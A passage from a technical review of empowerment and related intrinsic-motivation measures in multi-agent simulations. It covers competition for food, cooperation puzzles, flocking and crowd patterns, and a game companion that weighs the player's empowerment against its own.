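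A simulation could distinguish restraint from a stand-off by starting two equally strong agents with the left pendulum up and the right one down. If the left agent has more empowerment there than when both pendulums are up, and has enough torque to keep the right one down, then it gets less than it could when both end upright. In that case, the greedy rule leads it to an outcome that a better selfish strategist would avoid. If the right agent always gets its pendulum up anyway, each agent has the best position that its partner's strength allows.

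Repeating the experiment without the tendon would show whether the agents help each other up. If equal agents also got both pendulums upright when unconnected, their joint success would only mean that the tendon had not prevented it. If they succeeded at lower torques with the tendon than without it, each would be benefiting from the other's efforts, although neither intended it. The comparison would also help explain the threshold of 0.5. A single frictionless pendulum can in principle build up a swing from small, well-timed pushes, so the tendon, the greedy rule or the simulated time might be stopping weaker agents.

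The linear approximation matters most for the results on dominance. It measures sensitivity to weak pushes, and a pendulum near the top soon leaves the range in which the approximation is accurate. For example, if a push starts the upright one-metre pendulum moving at 1 radian per second, the linear formula gives a displacement of 9.4 radians, or one and a half turns, after 1.3 seconds. The full equation of motion gives about half that.

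A strong agent also has less need to be where small pushes have large effects. Tiomkin and colleagues restrict their method to weak agents partly because an agent with unlimited force could push the system into any state. Such an agent would have nearly the same true empowerment everywhere, so it would have little reason to prefer the upright position. The linear measure still gives that position a higher value because a small push has more effect there. Some of the dominance in very unequal pairs may therefore come from applying a measure designed for weak agents to a strong one. Computing empowerment from the full equations for a few pairs of torques, perhaps with a short list of allowed pushes, would test this.

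## Competing for a scarce resource and obtaining one jointly

Food that one agent eats is gone for the others, whereas a pendulum agent uses nothing up by standing upright, and the room in Capdepuy's bathroom problem is unchanged when an agent leaves it. In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, Guckelsberger and Polani (2014) simulated three empowerment maximisers that share one food supply and die if they go without food for too long.

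### Three agents and one food supply

Each agent is satisfied, in need or dead, and all three agents start in need. They take turns in a fixed order, and at its turn an agent either eats or idles. Eating takes 2 units from the supply and leaves the agent satisfied. If an agent idles or finds fewer than 2 units, it falls back into need if it was satisfied and dies if it was already in need. An agent can therefore survive by eating on every other turn it gets. Guckelsberger and Polani call this behaviour parsimonious and eating at every turn greedy.

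The supply holds at most 12 units and grows by 0, 1 or 2 units each turn. An agent senses its own condition and the level of the supply. It cannot sense the other agents, which affect it only through what they eat.

A simulation lasts eight rounds, in which three greedy agents would eat 48 units. The scarcity of the resource is the share of this demand that the supply cannot meet:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{initial stock} + \text{growth over eight rounds}}{48}.$$

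A store that starts empty and grows by 2 units per turn produces exactly 48 units, so its scarcity is 0. A store that starts full has a scarcity of 0.25 if it grows by 1 unit per turn and 0.75 if it never grows.

The horizon here is counted in rounds. A dead agent has no empowerment. An agent in need also has none if too little food is left, because it will die whether or not it tries to eat. Guckelsberger and Polani compare this to the psychologist Martin Seligman's concept of helplessness, in which nothing a person or animal does affects the outcome.

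### What an agent expects of the others

By the time an agent sees the result of its move, the other two have also moved, so it has to predict their actions to compute its empowerment. It first works out the effect of its own action as if it were alone, then adjusts for the growth of the supply and for what it expects the others to eat.

Guckelsberger and Polani gave the agents one of two initial assumptions about their peers. The greedy assumption is that peers eat at every turn. The parsimonious assumption is that they eat with probability one half, which approximates eating every second round. When an outcome differs from an agent's prediction, the agent corrects its expectations by only 0.1 in probability at a time, so the initial assumption continues to matter.

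The agents choose their actions by the greedy rule, but whether they also eat greedily depends on the calculation.

A small example shows how the assumption changes the choice. Suppose the supply no longer grows, 4 units are left, and a satisfied agent looks one round ahead. If it expects both peers to eat, nothing will be left at its next turn, whatever it does now. Eating and idling will have the same result at that turn, so either action is worth 0 bits now.

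If each peer eats with a probability of one half, the agent does better to idle, because some of the food it saves will probably still be there later. Eating leaves 2 units, which remain only if both peers idle, or one time in four. Idling leaves 4 units, and at least 2 of them remain three times in four. Having 2 units at its next turn gives the agent a choice between two distinguishable conditions, or 1 bit, so eating is worth 0.25 bits and idling 0.75.

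In their first experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani computed empowerment for every sensor state, with horizons of up to ten rounds. The next table shows their results alongside the change in the supply over one round, which follows from the rules and is an average for parsimonious peers.

| Scarcity | Assumed peers | Change if the agent eats / idles (units) | Highest empowerment, horizon 4 / 6 (bits) | Resulting behaviour |
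|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Greedy | 0 / +2 | 3.00 / 3.46 | Eats |
| 0 | Parsimonious | +2 / +4 | 1.95 / 1.73 | Mostly eats, indifferent at high levels |
| 0.25 | Greedy | −3 / −1 | 3.32 / 3.00 | Saves |
| 0.25 | Parsimonious | −1 / +1 | 2.14 / 2.10 | Eats at high levels, saves at low ones |
| 0.75 | Greedy | −6 / −4 | 1.00 / 0 | Saves at high levels with a short horizon, otherwise often indifferent |
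| 0.75 | Parsimonious | −4 / −2 | 1.81 / 0.64 | Saves from the start with a horizon above 3 |

With no scarcity and greedy peers, the agent can raise the level of the supply by idling but can never lower it. It eats because it has more options when the level is low, since it can still reach all the higher levels from there. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, because an agent that slightly underestimates its peers' appetite may find the supply exhausted.

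At a scarcity of 0.25, greedy peers make the resource level fall whatever the agent does. The agent cannot restore a high level once it is lost, so it tries to keep the level up. If it expects parsimonious peers instead, it can move the level in either direction and has the most options at an intermediate level. It therefore eats above a certain threshold and saves below it. With a longer horizon, the threshold is higher.

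At a scarcity of 0.75, an agent that expects greedy peers and looks far ahead expects every sequence of actions to end the same way. Its empowerment is therefore zero even while it could still eat, and it has no preference between eating and dying. This can also happen with a horizon of one round. Suppose an agent is in need and 6 units are left. It expects that if it eats, its peers will take the other 4 and leave it with no control at its next turn. If it idles, it dies. Both options give it 0 bits of empowerment, so it may idle. Guckelsberger and Polani call this behaviour suicidal and find it at resource levels below 7 units.

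Death leaves an agent with zero empowerment, which deterred the agents in the lava simulation, but this protects an agent only if staying alive offers more than zero empowerment. Guckelsberger and Polani conclude that looking further ahead is not always an advantage and suggest matching the horizon to how long the agent can expect to survive.

They also observe that the assumption giving agents the most control leads to the strategy with the best prospects of survival. The empowerment values only weakly support this, because the two assumptions differ in the peers' predictability as well as their appetite. Greedy peers are perfectly predictable, while parsimonious ones in effect toss a coin to decide whether to eat, which adds noise and lowers empowerment. A model in which parsimonious peers reliably ate every second round would separate the effect of restraint from that of unpredictability.

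### Who survives

The second experiment measured the share of agents still alive after four and eight rounds. It ran 50 simulations for each combination of 27 levels of scarcity, eight horizons and both assumptions, for a total of 21,600.

After eight rounds, the assumption made little difference. Survival dropped suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47, where the store starts with 2 units and grows by 1 per turn. The store provides 26 units in total, more than the 24 that three parsimonious agents need, but some arrive too late. All three agents start in need and must eat 6 units between them in the first round, when at most 5 are available.

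After four rounds, agents that expected parsimonious peers had survived much more often at scarcities above 0.47. At 0.75, all of them were still alive, even with a horizon of one round. The advantage is temporary, because the twelve units of food at this scarcity provide only six meals. If all three agents eat every round, the food is gone after two rounds and they die in the fourth. Eating every second round makes the food last through the third round and delays their deaths to the fifth.

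Survival after four rounds was better at 0.75 than at 0.47, even though the resource is scarcer at 0.75. The scarcity measure combines the initial stock with later growth, but a full store keeps agents alive for a while even if it never refills, so the measure is a poor guide to how much danger the agents face early on.

Guckelsberger and Polani infer that an agent does best individually if it assumes that its peers will act in the group's best interest. Under severe scarcity, this assumption is partly self-fulfilling, since three agents that each expect restraint all hold back. But the experimenters chose the assumption and, judging by the number of simulations, always gave all three agents the same one. The experiment therefore does not show whether agents would arrive at this assumption themselves, or how a parsimonious agent would fare among greedy ones.

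### Restraint as a side effect

An agent that leaves food in the store does so because a fuller store gives it more control later. This helps its peers, although its objective doesn't refer to them. Under the same objective, the agent can also benefit when peers die. Guckelsberger and Polani note that its empowerment may rise once it has revised its predictions, because there is then more food for it.

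Under these rules, an agent would notice little of the harm it does. Suppose the store starts with 12 units and never grows, and the agent that moves first eats every round while the other two eat every second round. The agent that moves last finds no food in the third round and dies, two rounds earlier than if all three had eaten every second round. The first agent lives as long as it would have if it had eaten less often, and senses only that the supply has run down.

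Restraint also differs from giving up food so that another agent can survive. With the same 12 units, one agent could survive all eight rounds on four of the six meals, but only if the other two went without and died early. Three agents that save equally all die in the fifth round. A group that cared about having a survivor would choose the unequal division, but an agent maximising its own empowerment has no reason to be one of the two that die early. Repeated dealings might give it a reason, but these agents cannot recognise each other or respond to what a particular peer has done.

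### Two discs and a string

The agents at the food supply can only leave something for each other. In a simulation from physics, two simulated animals obtain an object that neither could easily get alone. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, drove them with a quantity related to empowerment, called causal path entropy. It measures the diversity of the paths that a system could take over a given period from its present state x₀:

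$$S_c = -k_B \int \Pr(\text{path}\,|\,x_0)\,\ln \Pr(\text{path}\,|\,x_0)\; d(\text{path}).$$

The constant k_B only sets the units. A force then pushes parts of the system in the direction in which this diversity increases fastest,

$$F_j = T_c \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial q_j},$$

where q_j is the position of the part in question and T_c sets the strength of the force. With this force, a particle moved to the centre of its box, and a cart swung up a hanging pole and balanced it.

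Causal path entropy and empowerment both favour situations with many possible futures, but they count those futures differently. Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent could select and then sense, while path entropy counts all the paths that chance could produce. Random disturbances therefore reduce empowerment and increase path entropy. If the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, the causal entropic force vanishes, but an agent can still have empowerment.

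The cooperation puzzle is modelled on experiments in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants have to pull both ends of a rope together to get something. In the simulation, two discs represent the animals. Each is in a separate compartment with a light disc that serves as a handle. A string connects the two handles and passes around a movable bar that carries a target disc, which starts out of reach.

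Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling both ends together moves the target much more strongly than pulling one end. They also started the two animal discs at different distances, so that one might have lost its end of the string if the discs had not timed their pushes. The discs first aligned their positions, then pushed down on the handles together. This brought the target into reach, and both discs began to knock it about.

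### Whose future paths?

Wissner-Gross and Freer state explicitly that S_c covers the paths of the whole system, including both discs, the handles and the target. S_c is the same quantity for both discs, and the force on each disc depends on how that disc's position affects S_c. They describe the forcing of the two discs as independent, but this does not mean that each disc maximised its own possibilities.

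The two forces are thus parts of a single push towards greater diversity for the whole. Unless the puzzle's simulation departed from the general formula, the discs shared an objective, so their interests could not conflict. They are comparable to the two arms of one robot, or to Capdepuy's two climbers when he searched for the policies that gave them the highest summed empowerment. The puzzle shows that a measure of future options can produce well-timed joint action without a reward for the task, but not that selfish agents would find such joint action.

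A selfish version would have to specify which paths count as a disc's own. If only the disc's own movements counted, the target's arrival might even be a loss, because the target takes up room in the compartment. If the target's movements also counted, each disc would have a reason to bring the target within reach. Similarly, the pushable box in Klyubin and colleagues' grid world affected the agent's empowerment only if the agent could sense the box.

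Even then, the puzzle would be an easy test of cooperation, because both discs can reach the target once it comes down and neither uses it up. A harder version would let the target fall into only one compartment. Under the common objective, both discs would still pull if that increased the diversity of the whole system, but a selfish disc in the other compartment would have no obvious reason to pull.

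Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents driven by such forces might compete over future histories, as organisms compete for material resources. This comparison fits agents with separate objectives better than it fits the two discs.

### Does the force exist?

Published criticism has focused on the theory behind the force. In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) argues that the force should be zero in the examples. If a system moves in small time steps and its next state depends only on its present one, the entropy of its paths is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. When random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, as in these simulations, that sum is the same for every starting point. No direction then increases path entropy, so there is no force. Elastic collisions with the walls do not change this, because a bounce only mirrors the path the particle would otherwise have taken.

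Path entropy becomes infinite as the time steps become infinitely short. Kappen points out that one can replace it with a relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system and can depend on the starting point. But Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify a reference system, so Kappen considers their description incomplete.

Kappen notes that his proof does not apply if the calculation leaves some parts of the system unobserved, because the next observed state then no longer depends only on the present observed one. He thinks this might explain the cooperation and tool-use results, though not the particle in the box or the balancing pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not mention unobserved parts as a requirement. The simulated discs may well have moved as described, but it is unclear whether the published theory explains why.

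The objection does not apply to empowerment. Empowerment counts two routes to the same sensor reading only once, so it can differ between a corner and an open space even when the noise is the same in both.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, raises a question of priority, since he had published similar relations between force and entropy in 2004. He also calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised the research in the *New Yorker*. According to Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, they mainly targeted broader claims that Wissner-Gross had made outside the paper, especially in a video for his start-up, Entropica.

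Other researchers have given each agent its own path entropy to maximise. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) refers to earlier simulations in which populations of such agents formed spatial patterns. These simulations are closer to selfish maximisation than the string puzzle is, but a spatial pattern does not mean that the agents obtain anything together.

### Giving and pooling

Agents in the 2014 study can leave food in a common store, and the discs obtain an object together, but agents in these two simulations cannot give each other something they own. Capdepuy's climbers cannot do so either, and the bacteria in Burgos and Polani's model exchange only information. Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument about pooled resources has not been tested. These studies therefore do not show whether empowerment maximisers would pool or transfer a resource if they could.

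The food-supply world could provide a test with few changes. Guckelsberger and Polani already proposed letting the agents perceive and affect one another, in order to study selfishness and altruism. Each agent would also need its own store and an action that moves 2 units to another agent's store. Food would have to reach the agents unevenly, so that one sometimes has more than it can use while another is about to die.

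The new option of giving food away could raise an agent's empowerment simply by adding one more thing it can do. A control group should therefore be able to throw food away, with the same loss to itself and an equally visible result, but without feeding anyone. If agents gave food away no more often than the control group threw it out, the transfers would not be evidence of helping.

Whether the agents cooperate would also depend on what they can sense. An agent that senses only its own store gains nothing from keeping a peer alive unless the peer later gives something back. An agent that also senses the peer's condition has more outcomes to choose between while the peer is alive, because it can feed the peer or let it die. It would then have a selfish reason to feed a starving peer, but also a reason to prefer a peer that depends on it to one that can feed itself. An experiment should therefore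 record the peer's empowerment as well as its survival.

To test pooling, the experimenter could add a larger food source that opens only when two agents contribute to it in the same round, and vary how the agents divide the food. An equal division that leaves both better off requires only compatible interests. Cases in which one agent has to contribute before the other, or receives less than it put in, are more informative. The experimenter would also need to run each case with agents that maximise their summed empowerment. If only those agents achieved a joint gain, it would show that the selfish agents had missed an available opportunity.

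## Large groups: clusters, flocks and the loss of individual control

In a group of hundreds, each agent affects only the few agents near it, and its neighbours keep changing. Its control then depends on how crowded its surroundings are and how the crowd is arranged. Capdepuy and colleagues examined both in their 2007 paper.

### The best density

Between one and nearly a hundred agents moved at random on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles with joined edges, and no two could share a tile. Each agent's sensor counted the others on each of its four sides, up to a range of one, two or three tiles. The experimenters recorded how every possible move would have changed the sensor reading and computed one-step empowerment from these records.

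Empowerment was lowest on nearly empty and nearly full grids and highest in between. Blind empowerment peaked at the same medium density with all three sensors. When the agents knew their sensor reading before they moved, the density at which empowerment peaked depended on the sensor.

A short calculation accounts for the blind result with the shortest range. Let ρ be the share of tiles that hold an agent, and suppose an agent tries to move left. If the tile there is free, the agent moves and leaves an empty tile on its right. If another agent is there, it stays put with a neighbour on its left. Either way, it cannot end up with a neighbour on its right and none on its left. A move to the right rules out the mirror image. So whenever the agent has a neighbour on exactly one of these two sides, the reading reveals which of the two moves it made, which is worth 1 bit. This happens with probability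 2ρ(1 − ρ), so the blind empowerment is

$$E = 2\rho(1-\rho) \text{ bits.}$$

Moving up or down does not raise the value. It is zero on an empty or full grid and reaches its maximum of 0.5 bits when half the tiles are full.

In his thesis, Capdepuy also tried sensors that report only the total number of agents nearby. Agents with these sensors had no blind empowerment at any density. A move to the left makes a neighbour on the left more likely and a neighbour on the right less likely by the same amount, so the two changes cancel out in the total.

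Capdepuy and colleagues compare the density that suits a particular sensor to a biological niche, though they call the comparison speculative. As in the paper's first experiment, the agents made no choices. If many of them looked for the best density at the same time, they would change the density around each other.

### A thousand selfish agents

The paper's third experiment let the agents act on their own empowerment. A thousand agents shared a 100-by-100 grid of tiles, and each sensed only the number of agents in the 7-by-7 square around it. The simulation ran in epochs of a million moves. In the first epoch, the agents moved at random. After each epoch, the experimenters pooled all the agents' records from every epoch so far and computed an empowerment value for each sensor reading. In the next epoch, each agent moved towards the reading with the highest value. These moves rearranged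 the crowd, which changed the empowerment values and therefore how the agents behaved in the following epoch.

In some runs the crowd formed tight clusters, in others it split the world into regions of different density, and in others it alternated between dense and loose clusters. In one run, very dense clusters with a ring of agents around them formed after about 60 epochs and later faded. After about 700 epochs, a dense core appeared inside a ring that resembled a membrane, and it later developed regularly spaced holes and horizontal lines. Average empowerment sometimes rose sharply as a structure formed. Capdepuy and colleagues suggest that a structure can reinforce the behaviour that produced it, but every stable structure they had seen eventually gave way to a new behaviour.

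The rise was sharp only relative to very low values. The scale of the published graph ends at 0.007 bits, whereas an agent with five distinguishable results has 2.32 bits. The values were probably this low because of the sensor, which reported only a total. A step to the left takes an agent on one side of a cluster further in and an agent on the other side further out. The calculation pooled both cases, so the four directions were almost indistinguishable. Because the greedy rule always picks the highest value, differences of a few thousandths of a bit were enough to rearrange a thousand agents into striking patterns, even though they had almost no control to gain.

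Capdepuy's thesis repeats the experiment with a better sensor, which reports the average density within three tiles and whether each of the four sides is above or below that average. The selfish agents again formed dense clusters, evenly spaced crowds and regions of different density, and they ended with at most 0.60 bits each, little better than a crowd moving at random. To find out how much empowerment the same sensor allows, Capdepuy searched for the single behavioural rule that gave the group the highest empowerment when all agents followed it. The best rule arranged them in one long line that ran back and forth across the world in stripes, and gave them 1.38 bits. With a sensor for the four adjacent tiles only, the best rule produced branching lines and gave 1.20 bits, compared with 0.48 under random movement.

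He also searched for the best arrangement directly, without asking whether any behaviour would produce it. For 50 agents on a 10-by-10 grid that could sense the four adjacent tiles, the best arrangement was a checkerboard. An agent that stays in place sees nobody next to it. If it moves, it sees a neighbour on every side except the one it came from. Its five actions lead to five different readings, so it has the maximum empowerment of 2.32 bits.

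Capdepuy explains the poor selfish result by suggesting that an agent moving to a better place may leave its neighbours less room. We can test this explanation on the checkerboard. Suppose one agent moves left while the others stay still. The move harms the three agents next to its new position, which each lose one possible outcome and drop from 2.32 to 2 bits. But the agent that moved drops to 1 bit, because it can only stay or go back. A selfish agent that predicted this correctly would not move. Selfishness therefore does not break up the checkerboard, and the difficulty must lie in reaching an arrangement like it.

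The agents' reliance on outdated ratings may have contributed to that difficulty, which Capdepuy attributes to their effect on their neighbours. The agents in the thesis rated each sensor reading by its empowerment in the previous epoch. After the first epoch, the ratings came from a random crowd. Once a thousand agents had acted on them, the crowd was no longer random, and the same readings occurred in quite different situations. The agents were therefore always acting on outdated values. In his search for the group's best behaviour, by contrast, Capdepuy scored each rule only after the crowd had settled.

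An experiment could separate the two by having 999 agents follow the 1.38-bit rule while one agent acts selfishly on up-to-date values. If the selfish agent gained by breaking the rule, selfish agents would abandon the good arrangement even with accurate information.

### Agents that keep their future views varied

In other simulations, selfish agents do form an orderly group. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated agents that try to keep as many different future views open as possible. They call this principle future state maximisation and consider it closely related to empowerment.

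Fifty discs move on an unlimited plane. At each step, a disc can fly straight ahead at one of three speeds (8, 10 or 12 times its own radius per step) or turn 15 degrees left or right. Its view of the others is a ring of 40 segments, each dark if other discs cover more than half of it and light otherwise. For each of the five moves, the disc works out every position it could reach within four steps and counts the different views it would have there. It then makes the move with the highest count. The calculation assumes that the other discs fly straight on, and it ignores any future that begins with a collision.

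The agents stayed together and flew in almost exactly the same direction, although neither was part of their objective. Physicists measure alignment with an order parameter, the length of the agents' average heading vector. It is 1 when all agents fly in the same direction and close to 0 when their headings cancel out. These agents scored about 0.98, within 1% of a typical value for flocks of starlings. Collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control.

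Charlesworth and Turner argue that agents looking for variety end up in such a uniform group because the rule favours variety in an agent's future views, and an aligned group offers the most of it. A single disc more than about 25 radii away covers less than half a segment and disappears from view. Two agents that fly in opposite directions move 20 radii apart with every step, so they lose sight of each other after two steps. Agents that fly side by side remain visible to each other, and each can change what it sees by speeding up, slowing down or turning slightly.

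The alignment might also come from the agents' assumption that others keep flying straight, so Charlesworth and Turner tested agents that expected a certain amount of disorder. They measured the order this produced, gave the agents that value as their new expectation, and repeated the process. Expectation and behaviour converged on the same high level of order. However, the flock breaks into smaller groups if the agents start too far apart, and agents leave it more often when their horizon is below four steps.

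Every agent benefits from the others by its own measure. The plane contains nothing else to see, so a lone agent has the same blank view whatever it does. Agents help each other just by being visible, so none of them gives anything up. In a landscape with trees and hills, a lone agent would also have varied views, so it would gain less from the presence of others.

In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, Devereux and Turner (2023) replaced the count of views with their entropy, which also accounts for how often each view occurs. Fast agents with a moderate turning ability again formed aligned flocks. At other speeds and turning angles, the same objective produced disordered or circling groups, so whether agents align depends partly on how they can move.

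Members of a real flock may also want to go to different places. *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (Turley and Turner, 2026) gave two small groups in a flock of 50 agents different preferred directions. Agents in these groups chose the move that maximised the entropy of their future views plus a bonus for flying in their preferred direction. The rest maximised only the entropy and could not tell which agents had a preference.

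The flock stayed together when the bonus was small or the two directions differed little. When the bonus was large and the directions were far apart, the agents with a preference left on their own. At intermediate values, they left and some of the others followed. The followers were keeping their own views varied, which generally requires staying near other agents, and had no interest in the destination. An agent in this setting can therefore lead others without signalling to them and without their trying to help it.

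Turley and Turner then made every agent also align with its four nearest neighbours. The flock stayed together best when this alignment term had an intermediate strength. When the term was too strong, it overrode the preference for varied views that holds these groups together, and the flock could split into several groups that were each well aligned.

### Agents that avoid aligning

Shah and colleagues' 2026 flock behaved in almost the opposite way. It builds on the Vicsek model, a standard flocking model in which every agent moves at constant speed and turns towards its neighbours' average heading. Shah and colleagues also let each of the 125 agents steer, and computed how much influence each had over its own later heading, using the same method as for the linked pendulums.

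When the agents did not steer, the alignment rule soon brought the order parameter close to 1, and average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent steered to raise its own empowerment, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment remained much higher. The steering agents started with random headings, formed temporary filaments and then settled into a band that wrapped around the simulated world, with two streams moving through it in opposite directions.

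A common continuous version of the Vicsek model helps to explain this. In it, agent i's heading θᵢ changes according to

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = J \sum_{j} \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i) + \text{steering},$$

where the sum runs over its neighbours and J is the strength of the alignment. If the agent turns by a small angle δ, that deviation then changes at the rate

$$-J\,\delta \sum_{j} \cos(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

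When an agent flies in the same direction as its neighbours, the cosine of the angle between its heading and each of theirs is 1. Any deviation in its heading then shrinks, as it does for a hanging pendulum, so the agent's steering has little lasting effect. When the agent flies in the opposite direction, every cosine is −1 and a deviation grows, as it does for a pendulum balanced upright.

The formula also suggests why selfishness works better here than in Capdepuy's crowd. The term cos(θⱼ − θᵢ) is the same for agents i and j, so when an agent lowers its own sum by turning, it lowers its neighbours' sums by the same total. Individual neighbours may lose freedom to steer, but as a group they gain as much as the agent does. In the crowd, an agent could gain a better position by taking up its neighbours' room.

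This explanation is incomplete, because within each stream the agents fly the same way as most of their neighbours, which should reduce their control. Shah and colleagues think local alignment is probably close to 1 inside the band and drops abruptly where the streams meet. If so, the agents along the boundary should have most of the empowerment. The published average does not show how evenly the agents share it.

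| | Charlesworth and Turner | Shah and colleagues, selfish flock |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent senses | Where it sees other agents | Its own heading |
| What it tries to increase | Number of different views within four steps | Influence on its later heading |
| Built-in alignment | None | Turns towards neighbours' average heading |
| How it treats the others' future actions | Expects them to fly straight on | Counts them as noise |
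| Order parameter | About 0.98 | Near 0 |

Shah and colleagues attribute the contrast with future state maximisation partly to the choice of sensor. An agent that senses the others has nothing to control without them, so it has to fly with them to keep them in view. If an agent senses only its own heading, the others act on it as a force that changes that heading.

The two models also differ in their physics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensor. If Charlesworth and Turner's agents could sense only their own heading, they could reach the same nine headings within four steps wherever they were, barring collisions, because nothing in their world pulls an agent's heading towards its neighbours'. They would have no reason to join a flock or to fly against one. The opposing streams therefore depend on the built-in alignment as well as on the sensor. Giving the agents in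 the Vicsek flock the ring of 40 visual segments would show whether seeking varied views is enough to make them accept alignment.

### What order reveals about a group

Groups can also form patterns without trying to keep options open. In *Entropically Driven Agents*, agents walk at random on a grid and stay still while they touch at least two others. They have no objective, yet they collect in long, branching chains. Such a chain connects opposite sides of the grid once agents fill about 46% of the tiles, compared with 59% for agents placed at random. In *Swarming and Flocking Unified Through Aggregation* (2025), individuals follow rules for gathering and end up flying in the same direction, although no rule requires them to align.

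So neither clustering nor alignment shows that agents are cooperating, or even that they maximise anything. Finding out whether a pattern benefits the agents requires comparing their control with and without it. Members of the selfish flock do benefit on average, because they have more influence over their headings than agents that only follow the alignment rule. Agents in Capdepuy's selfish crowd have slightly more control than they would if they moved at random. But selfish agents can all gain without helping each other, as with the two pendulums.

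Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 100 agents in which 99 follow the altruistic policy for the benefit of one selfish leader. The leader's empowerment increased, and it flew against the rest of the flock while the others aligned with each other. Shah and colleagues describe this as the group giving up its own directional freedom for the sake of the leader's.

The steering formula leads to the same arrangement. The leader's steering has the greatest effect when all its neighbours fly the opposite way. The neighbours are then aligned with each other and have little control over their own headings. If 99 agents fly exactly one way and one flies the other, the order parameter is (99 − 1)/100, or 0.98. Charlesworth and Turner's flock has the same value, although its agents align because that keeps their own options open.

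The Vicsek rule aligns a flock anyway, so the helpers' altruistic policy may explain only part of their alignment. Most of the 99 helpers are also too far from the leader to affect it much. In the 125-agent flock, agents less than 1.76 units apart influenced each other about 700 times as strongly as those in the next distance band, and only about a tenth of all pairs were that close. But under a greedy rule, even a tiny effect can decide which way an agent turns, so distant helpers may still have been steering for the leader's benefit. A run with one selfish leader and 99 agents that do not steer would settle this. If the leader had as much empowerment there, the alignment rule alone would explain it.

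## Maximising another agent's empowerment

The pendulum agent that helped its neighbour up and the 99 flock members that steered for their leader maximised only the other agent's empowerment. They had no reason to protect their own ability to act, which a helper needs to keep helping. Other researchers have combined several agents' empowerment in one objective.

A selfish agent considers its effect on a neighbour only if that effect reaches its own sensor. If its objective also includes the neighbour's empowerment, the agent trades the two off when they conflict, using weights the experimenter chose. Such experiments can show what kind of help the measure produces and who loses by it, but not whether selfish agents would help.

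### Three terms in one rule

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, proposed that an agent supports another by raising its empowerment and opposes it by lowering it. They had in mind programs and robots that draw or make music with people. In the same year, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, turned the idea into a rule for a computer-controlled companion in a game. The companion takes the action a that maximises

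$$\alpha_P \bar{E}_P + \alpha_C \bar{E}_C + \alpha_T \bar{E}_T.$$

E_P is the player's empowerment and E_C is the companion's own. The bars stand for the values expected after the action, averaged over what the others might do. E_T is transfer empowerment, the capacity from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor state:

$$E_T = \max_{p(a_C)} I(A_C;\, S_P).$$

The transfer term keeps the companion within reach of the player, but it measures any kind of influence, so the ability to injure the player counts in the same way as the ability to heal it.

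In the well problem, if A looks two steps ahead, rescuing B lowers A's own empowerment from 1.58 bits to 1, as calculated earlier. A's transfer empowerment falls in the same way because both agents see the full state. Only B's empowerment rises, from 0 to 1 bit.

In the game, Guckelsberger and his co-authors used weights of 0.5 for the other agent's empowerment, 0.2 for the companion's own and 0.3 for transfer. With these weights, a rescue scores 1.00 and leaving B in the well scores 0.79, so A pulls B out. If the weight on B's empowerment were below about 0.37, with the weights still adding up to 1, A would leave B in the well, because A has more power over a trapped agent.

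### A companion in a dungeon

The game takes place in rooms joined by corridors. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns, and each can move, shoot or idle. Enemies always shoot at or chase the nearest opponent. The companion senses its own position, orientation and health, and any character within two units. It looks two steps ahead and has no instructions to protect or follow anyone.

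When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy, even if the enemy posed no threat to the companion. This came from the term for the player's empowerment, since a dead player has none. Guckelsberger and colleagues report that any positive weight on that term was enough. They argue that with a weight of zero, the companion has no access to what the player senses and would have no reason to save the player. But the transfer term also depends on the player's sensor, so it isn't obvious why that term alone would never lead to a rescue.

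At first, the companion looked too few steps ahead to protect the player well. It protected the player only if its lookahead was greater than the player's remaining health, so with a two-step lookahead it did not protect a player with two health points. In most games, an injured character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies, so its empowerment stays the same.

Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the companion's model so that a character's actions succeed with probability h/h_max, where h is its current health and h_max its maximum health. When an action fails, the character effectively idles. Every injury then immediately lowers empowerment, and the companion began to protect the player from harm as well as death. A longer lookahead would have had a similar effect but required more computation.

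The companion also followed the player from room to room. Its own empowerment was highest in the middle of a room and low in a corridor, where it could move in only two directions, so it would have stayed behind if it had maximised that alone. The transfer term drew it through the corridor when its weight was at least 0.3. In open space, the companion preferred the squares diagonally next to the player. The transfer term kept it close, while the player's term kept it off the squares directly beside the player, where it would have blocked a move.

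However, the companion sometimes fled from the player because it treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made it disregard any action by which the player would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They consider some coordination of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. The three agents at the food supply also behaved differently when their expectations of their peers changed, even though their objective stayed the same.

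In the last scenario, enemies threatened both characters at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion first escaped its own attacker, let the player take the hit, and then killed the player's attacker. If the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

The weights explain why the companion sacrifices itself. If either the companion or the player dies, that agent's term and the transfer term are zero. The companion therefore compares 0.5 times the player's empowerment with 0.2 times its own. Apart from chance and timing, it gives up its life whenever the player would have more than two fifths as much empowerment as the companion.

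Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by trial and error and describe the companion's behaviour in a few scenarios they designed for the purpose. They don't report success rates or compare it with other companions. The study is good evidence that one general rule can produce several recognisable kinds of help, but it doesn't show how reliably a companion would help in an unfamiliar game.

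### The same rule with a negative weight

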